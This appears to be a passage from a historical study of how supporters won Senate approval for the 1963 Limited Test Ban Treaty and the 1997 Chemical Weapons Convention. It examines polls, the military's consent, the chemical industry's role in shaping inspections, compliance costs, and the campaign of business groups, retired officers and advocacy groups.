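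Published polls may have influenced senators more than the committee's advertisements did. Graham found that surveys after the treaty's completion showed support from above 60 percent to above 80 percent. He argues that senators who had opposed Kennedy on other defense questions then saw no political benefit in fighting to the end. Senators had some warning of the public mood before they saw the text, because the Harris poll appeared on July 8. Graham, however, says the first polls to show such support came after negotiators initialed the treaty on July 25.

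Graham proposes a general rule that public support of 70 to 79 percent makes the political system act and deters opponents from challenging the decision. He wrote this in 1989, ten years before the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which had about that much support.

### The opposition

Experts, organizations and a bloc of determined senators campaigned against the treaty. Americans for National Security and the Liberty Lobby, a far-right pressure group, published a tract against it titled *The Moscow Treaty*. The title drew attention to the place of signing and to the Soviet government as the other party. Opponents may have stressed this connection because distrust of the Soviet Union was by far the most common reason for opposing a ban in the Harris poll.

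The military was a greater danger to the treaty. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2007) released a recording of Kennedy discussing the opposition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with Vice President Lyndon Johnson and others on July 9, before the final negotiations. According to the Miller Center's description of an August 5 tape, Kennedy and his aides wanted the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to hear witnesses who could offset the testimony of Teller and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

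Some senators shared the generals' doubts. As the floor debate began in September, a Senate subcommittee issued a report warning of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages" for the United States. Time's *The Congress* reported that six of the subcommittee's seven members supported the report. But when John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gave a passionate speech for the treaty, the chamber was nearly empty. In the first few days, the actress Marlene Dietrich, watching from the gallery, attracted more attention than any senator. The empty chamber suggests that the result was not in serious doubt.

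### What won the votes

The treaty's limited scope won over some senators before the committee's campaign began. According to Graham, a private survey in May 1963 found that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short in the Senate. That month Humphrey joined one of the strongest critics of a full ban, the Connecticut Democrat Thomas Dodd, in a resolution recommending a limited one. Cousins himself believed that leaving out underground tests allowed Kennedy to win Dodd's support.

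By the end of July, before Kennedy's August 7 meeting with the committee, officials expected an easy victory. They predicted at least 80 votes and perhaps 83, with about 20 senators firmly opposed, according to *Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a Reuters report in The Press. The final total was 80. If the forecast was sincere, nothing that happened in August and September increased the treaty's majority. Cousins's later remark that the treaty "just squeaked through" is hard to reconcile with either the forecast or the result.

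The forecast may have been partly a bluff, since predicting a large victory can persuade waverers to join the winning side. At almost the same time, the Federation of American Scientists counted only 56 safe votes. Its count was deliberately cautious, but it shows how many senators had not yet committed. Only 19 senators voted no and one was absent, so at least 24 of the 44 on the federation's two lists must have voted for the treaty. The committee may have helped keep such senators from turning against it, which would not appear as a gain over the officials' forecast.

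Ronald Terchek interviewed people in Washington in March and April 1964 for *The Making of the Test Ban Treaty* (1970). Drawing on his study, Graham notes that 23 senators had consistently voted against the administration on related issues, so another 11 could have defeated the treaty. At least three of the 23 must have supported it in the end. Terchek argued that citizens who follow the news and act together can set limits on what officials do.

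The citizens' committee could help to set such limits, but it could not settle a military question. A letter from a manufacturer or a sermon in a senator's home state might show that a yes vote was politically safe. Only the Joint Chiefs could credibly assure Richard Russell and the other members of the Armed Services Committee that the country would keep its lead in nuclear weapons. Kennedy won the Chiefs over with the promised safeguards and a good deal of personal persuasion.

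A letter to the president in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* later described the safeguards as instrumental in winning Senate and public support. Its writer wanted the government to fund the promised safeguards, and so had a motive to exaggerate their effect. But Kennedy evidently thought senators still needed reassurance. On September 9, as the floor debate opened, he agreed to assure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*.

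Kennedy needed Republican votes, and Dirksen, as party leader, might have turned enough of them against the treaty to defeat it. The federation had listed him as doubtful, but he came to support the treaty and spoke for it in the Senate. Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013), a newspaper column, describes his speech as instrumental. It also alleges that Kennedy won Dirksen's support by agreeing to drop an investigation of Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's former chief of staff. A column written fifty years later is weak evidence for a secret bargain, and Dirksen had less controversial reasons to change his position, including the polls and the support of Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs for the treaty.

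Officials had predicted 80 votes before Dirksen's speech and the formal assurances to the Senate, so their forecast complicates claims about the influence of Dirksen and the safeguards as much as claims about the committee's. The officials may already have counted on the chiefs' support, since Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had been trying to win them over during the negotiations. The military's consent was probably more important than the citizens' campaign, because without that consent doubtful senators in both parties would have had a respectable reason to vote no. The campaign made those senators less likely to look for such a reason.

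Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives the committee a larger role. He attributes the Senate's approval to the committee's efforts, the administration's lobbying and strong antinuclear feeling in the country, without trying to separate their effects. Antinuclear feeling was older than the committee, and SANE had done much to create it. If Wittner is right about the importance of that feeling, the peace movement contributed to the vote mainly through its years of agitation before 1963, not through its work in the seven weeks after the signing.

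The safeguards worked against the aims of the people who had campaigned for the treaty. Testing continued underground on a larger scale, and weapons designers used it to perfect missiles that could carry several warheads. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that the peace movement's apparent triumph had become "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies."

Supporters also disagreed about whether Kennedy could have obtained a broader ban. According to Graham, several of Kennedy's advisers believed that once he learned how much public support there was, he regretted not negotiating one. Cousins thought a partial ban was as far as the country could go then, given the mood of Congress and the hostile mail it had been receiving. He believed the real opportunity came in the months after the vote, when the new president, Lyndon Johnson, could have presented a complete ban as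 a memorial to Kennedy. Johnson would still have needed an agreement with Moscow on inspections.

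## The chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1963 test ban put no duties on private companies, so business executives could endorse it without burdening their firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention meant paperwork and inspections for chemical companies, yet their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), had supported a ban on chemical weapons since 1978. Almost twenty years later, in March 1997, a CMA executive said that whenever he tried to sell the treaty to a senator, the senator "acts surprised" (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

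The chemical industry's endorsement of the Chemical Weapons Convention was more persuasive because it was surprising. Opponents, however, argued that large companies supported the treaty because they could absorb rules that would cripple smaller competitors, and that some hoped to sell more chemicals abroad. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard both sides' accounts of the industry's support on April 15, 1997, nine days before the Senate approved the treaty.

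### Why companies turned against chemical weapons

Part of the US chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War. It then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for Congress. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

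The industry was still close to the military in the early 1960s. A group of officers and executives, which chemical companies funded, joined the Army's Chemical Corps in lobbying for more research on chemical and biological weapons. Pentagon spending on that research rose from $35 million a year in 1959 to $158 million in 1964, according to HuffPost's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*

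The Vietnam War made military work a liability for chemical companies. The public blamed them for napalm, which burns its victims, and for Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that US forces sprayed on forests. Winzoski (2011) argues in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* that companies came to support banning chemical weapons largely to repair reputations damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. They refused to produce the Army's new binary weapons, which combine two less toxic ingredients into a nerve agent, and later helped negotiate the treaty.

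The Office of Technology Assessment also thought reputation mattered, but it gave other reasons for the CMA's decision in 1978. Chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no military business. The CMA also expected diplomats to write a treaty with or without its help, and it wanted to help shape the rules.

In 1997 the industry stressed the sales it would lose to the treaty's trade penalties if the United States stayed out. The penalties cannot explain its early support, because they were proposed after 1978. Joseph Biden of Delaware, the committee's senior Democrat, said that US negotiators had insisted on them under Presidents Reagan and Bush. They may explain why the CMA lobbied so hard once the treaty was before the Senate.

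### How the industry helped to write the inspection rules

The CMA's board formally committed the association to work for a treaty in October 1987. Senior executives from ten major companies then met regularly with US officials to discuss the unsettled parts of the text. In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended a conference in Canberra, Australia. The companies represented had about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the main Western countries and Japan pledged at the conference to work for a global ban. Industry experts then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

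The convention's negotiators needed help because many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary commercial products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink, and a single reaction turns it into mustard agent. In 1991 Pugwash, an informal forum for scientists and officials, and the Swedish peace institute SIPRI published a study of how inspectors could track thiodiglycol. The study clarified many technical questions about inspecting industry, according to IDSA (2012), an Indian defense institute.

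The CMA also tested the reporting forms and ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led its work on the treaty, said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what was technically sound.

In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and its foreign counterparts proposed extending inspections to every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, with plants chosen at random. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, which have both commercial and military uses, and most of these plants were in Western countries. Under the associations' proposal, any one plant would seldom be inspected, and Western companies would share the burden with competitors elsewhere. Governments would also find it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory.

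Negotiators adopted much of this plan, although the US government narrowed it to keep inspectors away from secret military sites. The wider coverage probably helped bring in many of the smaller producers whose complaints opponents took up in 1997. No witness at the April 15 hearing mentioned it, although it would have supported the charge that big companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves.

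### Who had to report and who faced inspection

The administration expected the treaty to affect about 2,000 US companies, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House campaign sheet. A company's obligations depended on how easily its chemicals could be turned into weapons. The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. It also covers large producers of "discrete organic chemicals", a category that includes most other carbon compounds.

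The US numbers in the table below come from Biden's statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and the trade rules from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Chemicals | Examples | US plants or companies covered | Duties | Sales to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin, mustard agent | 11 plants | Detailed reports, inspections | Banned |
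| Schedule 2: key ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, the pesticide Amiton | Fewer than 35 plants | Detailed reports, inspections of larger users and producers | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use for three years, then banned |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | About 100 plants | Detailed reports, random inspections of larger producers | Allowed with a certificate; members may tighten the rule after five years |
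| Discrete organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Up to 1,800 companies | Short form, small chance of inspection | No limit |

About nine in ten of the companies only had to file a short form each year. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, brought a copy to the hearing. Companies had to give the plant's name and location, a contact person and a range for total production, such as more than 10,000 metric tons. They did not have to say which chemicals the plant made.

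The remaining 140 or so companies had to file more detailed reports and could expect routine inspections. Most of them were larger firms that belonged to the CMA, so the association was endorsing a treaty whose heaviest duties would fall on its own members. Reinsch expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites in the United States each year.

Companies that filed only the short form could still be inspected. The treaty allowed up to 20 routine inspections a year in the United States among producers of Schedule 3 chemicals and discrete organic chemicals, though officials said producers of discrete organic chemicals would have none for the first three years. After that, with about 1,900 producers in the two groups, each would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being inspected in a given year.

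Helms distrusted the total of 2,000 because the government's earlier estimates had been much higher, falling from 11,200 facilities in 1993 to 6,300 in 1994 and 3,000 in 1996. Biden quoted a letter from a former commerce secretary and the head of the Small Business Administration, who said many companies had turned out to produce too little to report. The two also expected exemptions for entire industries, including brewers and makers of many plastics.

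This explanation is plausible, but the lower figure was less certain than the White House suggested, because the treaty's members were not due to confirm some of the exemptions until May 6, after the Senate vote. Helms also said that only 668 facilities had told the government they expected to have duties under the treaty.

### What compliance would cost

Two small producers of discrete organic chemicals expected to spend $1,500 to $2,000 on the paperwork, according to estimates that Helms read out, while a large diversified company expected to spend $250,000. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, thought an inspection might cost up to $50,000. Sterling Chemicals estimated that preparing for and completing one would cost $200,000 to $300,000 or more.

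By Johnson's figure, a small producer that spent $2,000 a year on paperwork and had a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 inspection would pay an average of about $2,500 a year. Environmental rules cost the US chemical industry about $4.9 billion in 1992, so the CMA's members were used to regulation on a much larger scale.

Kevin Kearns, president of the United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, objected that such estimates left out the time needed to find out whether a factory used any of the chemicals. He accepted that filling in the form might take only two and a half hours, but said the search might take hundreds, and that a company that could be fined $50,000 for a mistake would not rush. His concern about the search was reasonable, but companies that merely used common chemicals did not have to report them, so many of his members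 would have had little to look for.

### The penalty for staying out

The treaty restricts trade with countries that do not join. American officials had wanted this rule to put pressure on hostile governments, but it would have applied to the United States if the Senate had refused consent.

When the treaty took effect, as it was due to do on April 29, 1997, its members could no longer sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. This had little commercial effect because these chemicals have almost no civilian use. The restrictions on Schedule 2 chemicals were the main concern. Members could sell these to a non-member that certified a peaceful purpose for three years, but from April 29, 2000, they could trade them only with one another. If the United States had still been outside the treaty then, a German company could not have bought thiodiglycol from an American supplier or sold it to an American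 customer. Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals could continue with certificates, unless members later agreed to stricter limits.

The CMA gave inconsistent estimates of how much money was at stake. In the autumn of 1996 it warned that US companies could lose $600 million a year in exports. Helms said that the association had lowered its upper estimate to $227 million by March 10, 1997. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, acknowledged at the hearing that the figure should have been $500 million to $600 million in imports and exports combined. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had said at the same hearing that $600 billion was at risk, more than the industry's total annual sales.

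Helms also asked about Amiton, a pesticide whose exports, he said, made up more than half of the CMA's new figure and went mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. If he was right, the United States would have lost those sales by joining, not by staying out, because members could not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members after 2000. Webber did not have the numbers and promised to send an analysis. According to the printed record, it was unavailable when the hearing went to press.

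Even the highest estimated loss, $600 million, would have been only about 1 percent of the industry's annual exports of more than $60 billion, and a loss of $227 million would have been less than half of 1 percent. Webber said his greatest fear was that other countries would go beyond what the treaty required. Germany had already announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members from April 29, and American companies did not know how far these would reach. Helms doubted that Europeans would put up barriers against their own subsidiaries, which made up a little under 30 percent of the CMA's membership.

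The lost-sales argument was therefore weaker than the CMA's early figures suggested, but it was politically useful. Senators skeptical of arms control could say they were protecting American exporters. The threat was also easier to explain than the inspection rules.

### Large companies, small companies and a disputed endorsement

The CMA represented 193 companies with more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to produce basic chemicals. *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House sheet from the day of the hearing, lists its main allies:

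- the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, with more than 260 members, most of them small makers of specialty chemicals;
- the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, whose industry later objected to similar inspections for biological weapons;
- the Biotechnology Industry Organization, with more than 650 member companies and affiliates.

Some of the other business supporters had much less at stake. *Business backs the CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, names senior executives from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, but also from the toy maker Hasbro. Support from a toy executive gave senators no information about the cost of inspecting a chemical plant, although it might provide some political cover.

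Of the witnesses at the hearing, only Webber and Reinsch spoke for the treaty. The main witness against it was Steve Forbes, who ran the business magazine *Forbes* and had sought the Republican presidential nomination in 1996. Forbes took up an argument that former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld had made a week earlier: big companies have the staff to deal with regulators and may even welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Forbes said that new companies had rushed in when the government deregulated airlines and telephones.

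Forbes said the CMA's motives were honorable. But if large companies stood to gain from rules that hurt others, their endorsement was poor evidence that the rules were bearable for everyone. Webber replied that a third of the CMA's members had annual sales of less than $100 million. Support from specialty chemical makers was probably a better answer, because most of them were small and did not share the large companies' interests.

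The opponents' business witnesses made a mixed case. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while he was unsure how the treaty would affect him. After Spears had left, Biden said that the company would not face inspection. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock warned in a letter of costs of up to $500,000 a year, but admitted that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty. Biden had listed oil refineries among the exempt industries.

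Sterling Chemicals' chief executive, Robert Roten, sent the committee a letter expressing many misgivings about costs and trade secrets. Webber answered that only the day before, Sterling's vice chairman had signed a letter from the CMA's board urging approval. Roten had not asked senators to reject the treaty, so the two letters did not flatly contradict each other, but they suggest that a trade association's endorsement can conceal considerable worry among its members.

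Many smaller firms had not heard of the treaty. The US arms control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on it in early 1993, and only 110 took part. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the CMA had kept its own members well informed, but most smaller firms had lacked the time or money to follow the negotiations. It also expected the paperwork to be a greater burden for small companies relative to their size. Helms was right that these firms' silence did not imply consent, but it did not imply opposition either.

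Both sides wanted to claim the support of the National Federation of Independent Business, a large lobby for small firms. Opponents said during a Senate floor debate that the federation was against the treaty. Dan Danner, a federation vice president, told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1997 that this was "100% incorrect" and that the federation now believed the treaty would not affect its members.

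The White House printed Danner's statement under the heading "Business backs the CWC", although he had only denied opposing the treaty and had not endorsed it. Kearns told the committee that the federation's view was irrelevant because most of its members were tiny businesses, such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies, that did not handle chemicals. That was a fair reason to give its views on inspections little weight. But opponents had been the first to cite the federation, and Danner's correction took away their best-known small-business ally.

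### Trade secrets

Johnson, of Dixie Chemical, feared losing his company's secrets, though he supported the treaty's aim and did not find the paperwork unduly burdensome. Large companies make commodity chemicals such as ethylene by methods that anyone can license or look up, so an inspector would learn little of value. A specialty producer like Dixie makes small batches by methods it has developed itself, and an inspector who saw the temperatures, pressures and catalysts could leave with the knowledge that kept the company in business.

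Biden compared Johnson's chance of an inspection to winning the lottery, but a 1 percent chance each year is much higher and adds up to nearly one in five over twenty years. Reinsch gave a better answer when he said that, before any inspection, officials would ask the company what it needed to hide and negotiate an agreement that kept inspectors away from it. Inspectors at Dixie would need only enough access to confirm that it was not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

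The CMA had once shared Johnson's fear. In 1989 Carpenter said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential." Webber told Helms that negotiators had since dealt with the problem. Companies could now negotiate the terms of routine inspections, and inspectors who disclosed secrets faced personal liability. The trial inspections gave Webber some basis for this confidence, but the CMA had chosen and run them itself.

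Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a former arms control official, was more worried about challenge inspections. A member country that suspects a violation can demand one at any site, whether or not it makes chemicals, and need not name the exact place until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member executive council vote to stop it.

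Bailey described government trials in which chemists analyzed soil and water from outside two chemical plants. At one, they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the plant made it. Keeping inspectors out of sensitive rooms would not have prevented these discoveries. But the Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that inspections might add only slightly to the threat of industrial espionage, because a determined spy had many other methods.

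A US company could also refuse a challenge inspection. Biden said the government would then need a search warrant, and he offered to attach a condition requiring evidence of a probable violation. Bailey objected that Iran or Russia could adopt similar protections and keep inspectors out too. Biden complained that the treaty's critics called it unconstitutional and then attacked the remedy for weakening inspections. Bailey replied that both criticisms could be true.

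The Senate later attached a condition requiring the president to certify that no samples from inspections would leave the United States, perhaps partly to protect business secrets. Krepon and colleagues thought the treaty already protected those secrets well enough and expected China, Russia and Iran to copy the restriction. They attributed the condition more to a concession by White House staff than to Republican demands.

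Companies' later behavior suggests that they found the inspections tolerable. Five years after the vote, *Terrorism. Industry prevention and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) described the CMA, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, as a long-standing supporter of the treaty. This is weak evidence about small specialty firms, since large companies continued to dominate the association.

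### The charge of profiting from hostile states

The angriest exchange concerned exports. When Kerry said that American companies would lose sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty, Forbes answered that the country should not want "blood money" from selling chemicals to places such as Iran and China. Kerry replied that US law already prohibited such sales. Webber, who testified later, said he was outraged by suggestions that his industry backed the treaty to supply dangerous chemicals to hostile governments.

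The treaty did not require the United States to drop its export controls. Reinsch said the government would keep restricting sales to Iran and Libya even if they joined the treaty. It would also remain in the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments that restrict exports of chemical weapons ingredients.

But Helms showed that the industry did want easier trade. Carpenter had once told the committee that an effective treaty might help loosen export controls on the industry's products. Under questioning, Webber confirmed that the CMA had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce those controls, although he said the CMA had never favored ending them for the ingredients of chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment had listed the prospect of freer trade as a strong incentive for the industry to support the treaty.

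This shows that the CMA had a financial interest beyond avoiding trade penalties, but not that companies wanted to arm Iran. They could hope for less paperwork on sales to ordinary customers and still oppose sales to a weapons program. Given that interest, senators had reason to discount the CMA's assurances about export controls more than its estimates of inspection costs.

Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, told the witnesses that commerce mattered but would not decide his vote. He wanted to know whether the treaty would help or hurt American soldiers who might face chemical weapons. Webber could tell him that companies would accept inspectors, but the campaign needed retired commanders to address the treaty's effect on soldiers.

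## The joint campaign of business, retired officers and advocacy groups in 1996 and 1997

The CMA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Chemical Weapons Convention both when the White House withdrew it in September 1996 and when the Senate approved it seven months later. In between, retired commanders, business executives, scientists and religious groups joined the industry in a much larger campaign.

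### The withdrawal in September 1996

Clinton missed his easiest chance to win Senate approval of the treaty. He submitted it in November 1993, when Democrats held the majority, but did little to promote it before Republicans won control a year later. In June 1996 the Senate agreed to vote by September 14.

Opponents made better use of that summer than supporters did. Before the planned vote, the Center for Security Policy, a conservative Washington think tank headed by Frank Gaffney, faxed senators and reporters eight "decision briefs" attacking the treaty as "fatally flawed". Most senators never saw them, according to Krepon and colleagues, but many Republican aides accepted them without question. By late August some of those aides were refusing to meet the chemical industry's lobbyists, so the companies could not explain to them why they thought the inspections were tolerable.

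On September 9 Caspar Weinberger, who had been Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, urged a meeting of senators to reject the treaty. He brought a letter from more than fifty former officials of the Reagan and Bush administrations. The signers included Dick Cheney, another former defense secretary, and General Merrill McPeak, a former head of the Air Force, as well as some people few senators would have known. The White House had indicated that its most senior officials would attend, but it sent John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whom Weinberger outranked.

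Two days later Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, wrote to Trent Lott that the country should pass up "illusory arms control measures". He wanted a treaty that covered every country able to make chemical weapons and that inspectors could effectively verify. Opponents said they had the votes to win, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked Lott to withdraw the treaty.

Nobody knows how the vote would have gone, because opponents had good reason to exaggerate their strength and several Republicans had not committed themselves. Any comparison with April 1997 is therefore between an actual result and one that the White House feared.

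### What changed in seven months

| | September 1996 | April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | In favor | In favor |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | In favor | In favor |
| Retired commanders | No widely circulated list of supporters | 17 in a joint letter of support |
| Presidential election | Eight weeks away | Over |
| Date for the treaty to take effect | Not yet set | April 29 |
| White House effort | Led mainly by Holum | Led by the president and his cabinet |
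| Conditions | Those in Richard Lugar's committee resolution | 28 agreed |
| Bob Dole | Against | In favor |

The changes are hard to separate because several of them caused others. On October 31, 1996, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the treaty, which started a 180-day countdown to its entry into force. The deadline pushed the White House and the outside groups to organize. White House officials then negotiated conditions with Republican senators, and Dole cited those conditions when he changed his mind. Measuring the effect of the retired commanders alone would require a case in which they spoke up and nothing else changed.

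Despite the deadline, officials rescheduled the meeting to approve a campaign plan four times before holding it in mid-December, according to Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*. The deadline helped both sides. As April 29 approached, opponents found delay harder to defend, but the White House also became more willing to make concessions to get a vote. Jesse Helms, who wanted to reorganize the State Department, and Lott could therefore both demand more in return.

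The conditions were less new than the table suggests. The White House opened negotiations in January 1997 with twelve conditions, many of which overlapped with Lugar's resolution from the year before. Senators who wanted the reassurance these conditions offered could have had some of it in September 1996. However, negotiators later added many more conditions, and Republicans could take credit for them in a way they could not for Lugar's.

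The end of the 1996 presidential election may have mattered as much as anything the campaigners did. Parachini argues that several Republicans who voted yes in 1997 could hardly have given Clinton a victory while Dole was trailing him. Those senators might have changed their position without any new endorsements.

Turnover in the Senate made the treaty harder to approve, so it cannot explain the gain. Several Republicans who favored an active American role abroad retired in 1996, including Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas and William Cohen of Maine. Both later helped the treaty, Kassebaum by signing a public letter and Cohen as Clinton's new defense secretary.

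### Three coalitions and the tax law on lobbying

Shortly after the election, the leaders of several arms control groups agreed to concentrate on the treaty. Republican presidents had negotiated it, and industry and the military supported it. The leaders reasoned that if it failed anyway, treaties without those advantages had little hope.

The campaign worked mainly through the Poison Gas Task Force, which brought together more than twenty organizations, including business, environmental and religious groups. John Parachini chaired it from the Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The task force confined itself to public education because many of its members were charities. Tax law limited how much they could spend on asking senators to vote for the treaty, but not how much they could spend on sending out facts about it.

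Groups that wanted to make that request met separately each week as the Monday Lobby. Many of them had registered to lobby Congress. The Stimson Center and the trade associations did not attend. The CMA held its own strategy meetings for lobbyists from its member companies and allied associations, which were not charities and did not face the same limit.

The three coalitions had no formal coordination. People who belonged to more than one had to attend many extra meetings, but they passed information among the coalitions. Parachini also met with a small group of government officials every Thursday, and several leaders of outside groups met with a senior official every Monday. These leaders sometimes passed complaints from Senate aides to the White House and brought back explanations.

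The division also let each coalition send messengers suited to each senator. Company lobbyists could get into Republican offices where arms control activists had few contacts, while the Monday Lobby's members could reach voters. The Council for a Livable World and 20/20 Vision, two groups with activists around the country, distributed 27,000 postcards explaining the treaty. More than 30,000 customers of Working Assets, a telephone company that promoted political causes, sent messages to the Senate. In March more than a hundred people in gas masks rallied at the Capitol.

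In 1996 the Senate had received almost no mail about the treaty, so even routine letters were a change. Krepon and colleagues acknowledge that such methods lose much of their value through overuse, and that many offices give more weight to a single letter from a prominent constituent. An organizer at 20/20 Vision therefore looked for community leaders in the states of undecided senators, much as the scientists campaigning for the 1963 test ban had asked local businessmen to write.

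In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Thomas Moore (1997) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, accused the administration of possibly using federal money illegally to lobby Congress. He gave no details to support the charge.

### Retired commanders and veterans

Neither the arms control groups nor the companies could speak with authority about what the treaty would mean for soldiers. Business Executives for National Security, an organization of business leaders interested in defense, recruited retired officers who could. Its new president, Thomas McInerney, was a retired Air Force lieutenant general with unusually good access to other retired officers. He and a colleague, Erik Pages, led the recruiting with help from Michael Krepon, the Stimson Center's president.

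On April 4, the White House announced that seventeen retired generals and admirals had signed a letter supporting the treaty. They included three former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, five former heads of individual services and Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded allied forces in the 1991 Gulf War. They wrote that they had all prepared troops for chemical warfare and knew that the weapons had little military use. The United States was already destroying its own stockpile, and the treaty would make other countries do the same. The text appears in a White House bulletin, the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC support continues to grow*.

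Two of the seventeen, McPeak and Admiral Wesley McDonald, had signed Weinberger's letter against the treaty seven months earlier. Their support was valuable because nobody could dismiss them as people who favored every arms control agreement. But the White House bulletin listed their names without mentioning that they had changed sides or explaining why.

Helms continued to cite the opponents' list, saying at a hearing the following week that "more than 50" generals, admirals and former senior officials opposed the treaty, according to the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. If he was counting from the September letter, at least two of the signers had already left the list.

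Several veterans' organizations also joined the campaign for the treaty. James Jeffords, a Vermont Republican, gave a Senate speech in March titled "Veterans Say 'Ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention'". The president thanked veterans' groups at a White House event the day before the vote (Clinton, 1997, *Remarks on the Chemical Weapons Convention and an Exchange With Reporters*). These groups had members in every state, so they could offer a wavering senator support among constituents that seventeen famous officers could not. The opponents' best-known military supporters were individual retired officers.

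Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, claimed that "the overwhelming majority of our veterans" backed the treaty, but he cited no survey. An organization's endorsement reflects the view of its leaders, and veterans had prominent spokesmen on both sides.

Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, listed Powell, Schwarzkopf and other supporters in his floor speech for the treaty, then said that neither former nor present officials should sway the Senate. He said he was speaking for the troops who might face poison gas (Congressional Record, 1997). Stevens had spent a month in Geneva observing the negotiations in the 1980s, so he had less need than most of his colleagues to rely on other people's judgment. He presumably listed the supporters anyway because he thought their names would help persuade someone.

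The business executives' group also gave political advice. On the day the debate opened, McInerney and Stanley Weiss, the group's founder, published an article urging Clinton to give Helms the State Department reorganization he wanted in return for the treaty. The White House had already agreed to the reorganization the week before, but the article gave conservatives a businesslike defense of the bargain, on the grounds that Helms was right about the department and the treaty would make Americans safer.

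### Editorials, faxes and rival polls

Editorials are the campaign's best-documented product. The National Security News Service, a small organization that supplied material to journalists, sent more than 800 packets on the treaty to editorial writers and followed up with hundreds of telephone calls. Krepon and colleagues count 171 editorials for the treaty in 102 newspapers and 17 against it in nine. The count shows that the press favored the treaty, but it doesn't measure the packets' influence, because some of the 102 newspapers would surely have supported a ban on poison gas without prompting.

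Campaigners sent the editorials to every senator and made special packets for individual states. A week before the vote, Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, received thirteen editorials from eight Florida papers, with a note that no paper in the state had opposed the treaty. Senators want newspapers to endorse them at election time, but Mack voted no and evidently did not think the issue would hurt him much.

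The task force also tried to match Gaffney's faxes. It sent 18 two-page bulletins to about 700 government and press offices, while Gaffney sent 26. From February the White House issued its own bulletins, at least seven of which were based on endorsements, articles or polling from outside groups. John Hilley, Clinton's chief lobbyist in Congress, walked the Senate halls handing out a task force fax that summarized Schwarzkopf's support. Parachini admits that the value of these exchanges is debatable. They probably helped most by correcting an impression from 1996, when Gaffney's output had made it seem that only opponents felt strongly.

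The task force's most useful purchase was a poll, which found that 84 percent of 1,000 adults supported a treaty banning chemical weapons and 13 percent opposed it. Parachini asked the Mellman Group, which worked for Democrats, to collaborate on it with Wirthlin Worldwide, whose clients had included Reagan and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee. Wirthlin added the questions to a survey it ran every other week on many subjects. Lugar was then comfortable releasing the results himself, and his February 28 press conference drew seventeen journalists and seven television cameras.

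The two pollsters made it hard for Republicans to dismiss the survey as a Democratic product. Self-described conservative Republicans preferred, by two to one, a Senate candidate who favored such a treaty, which addressed the fears of Republicans facing reelection. But the poll was less independent than the treaty's supporters suggested, because the task force had commissioned it and Parachini had helped write the questions.

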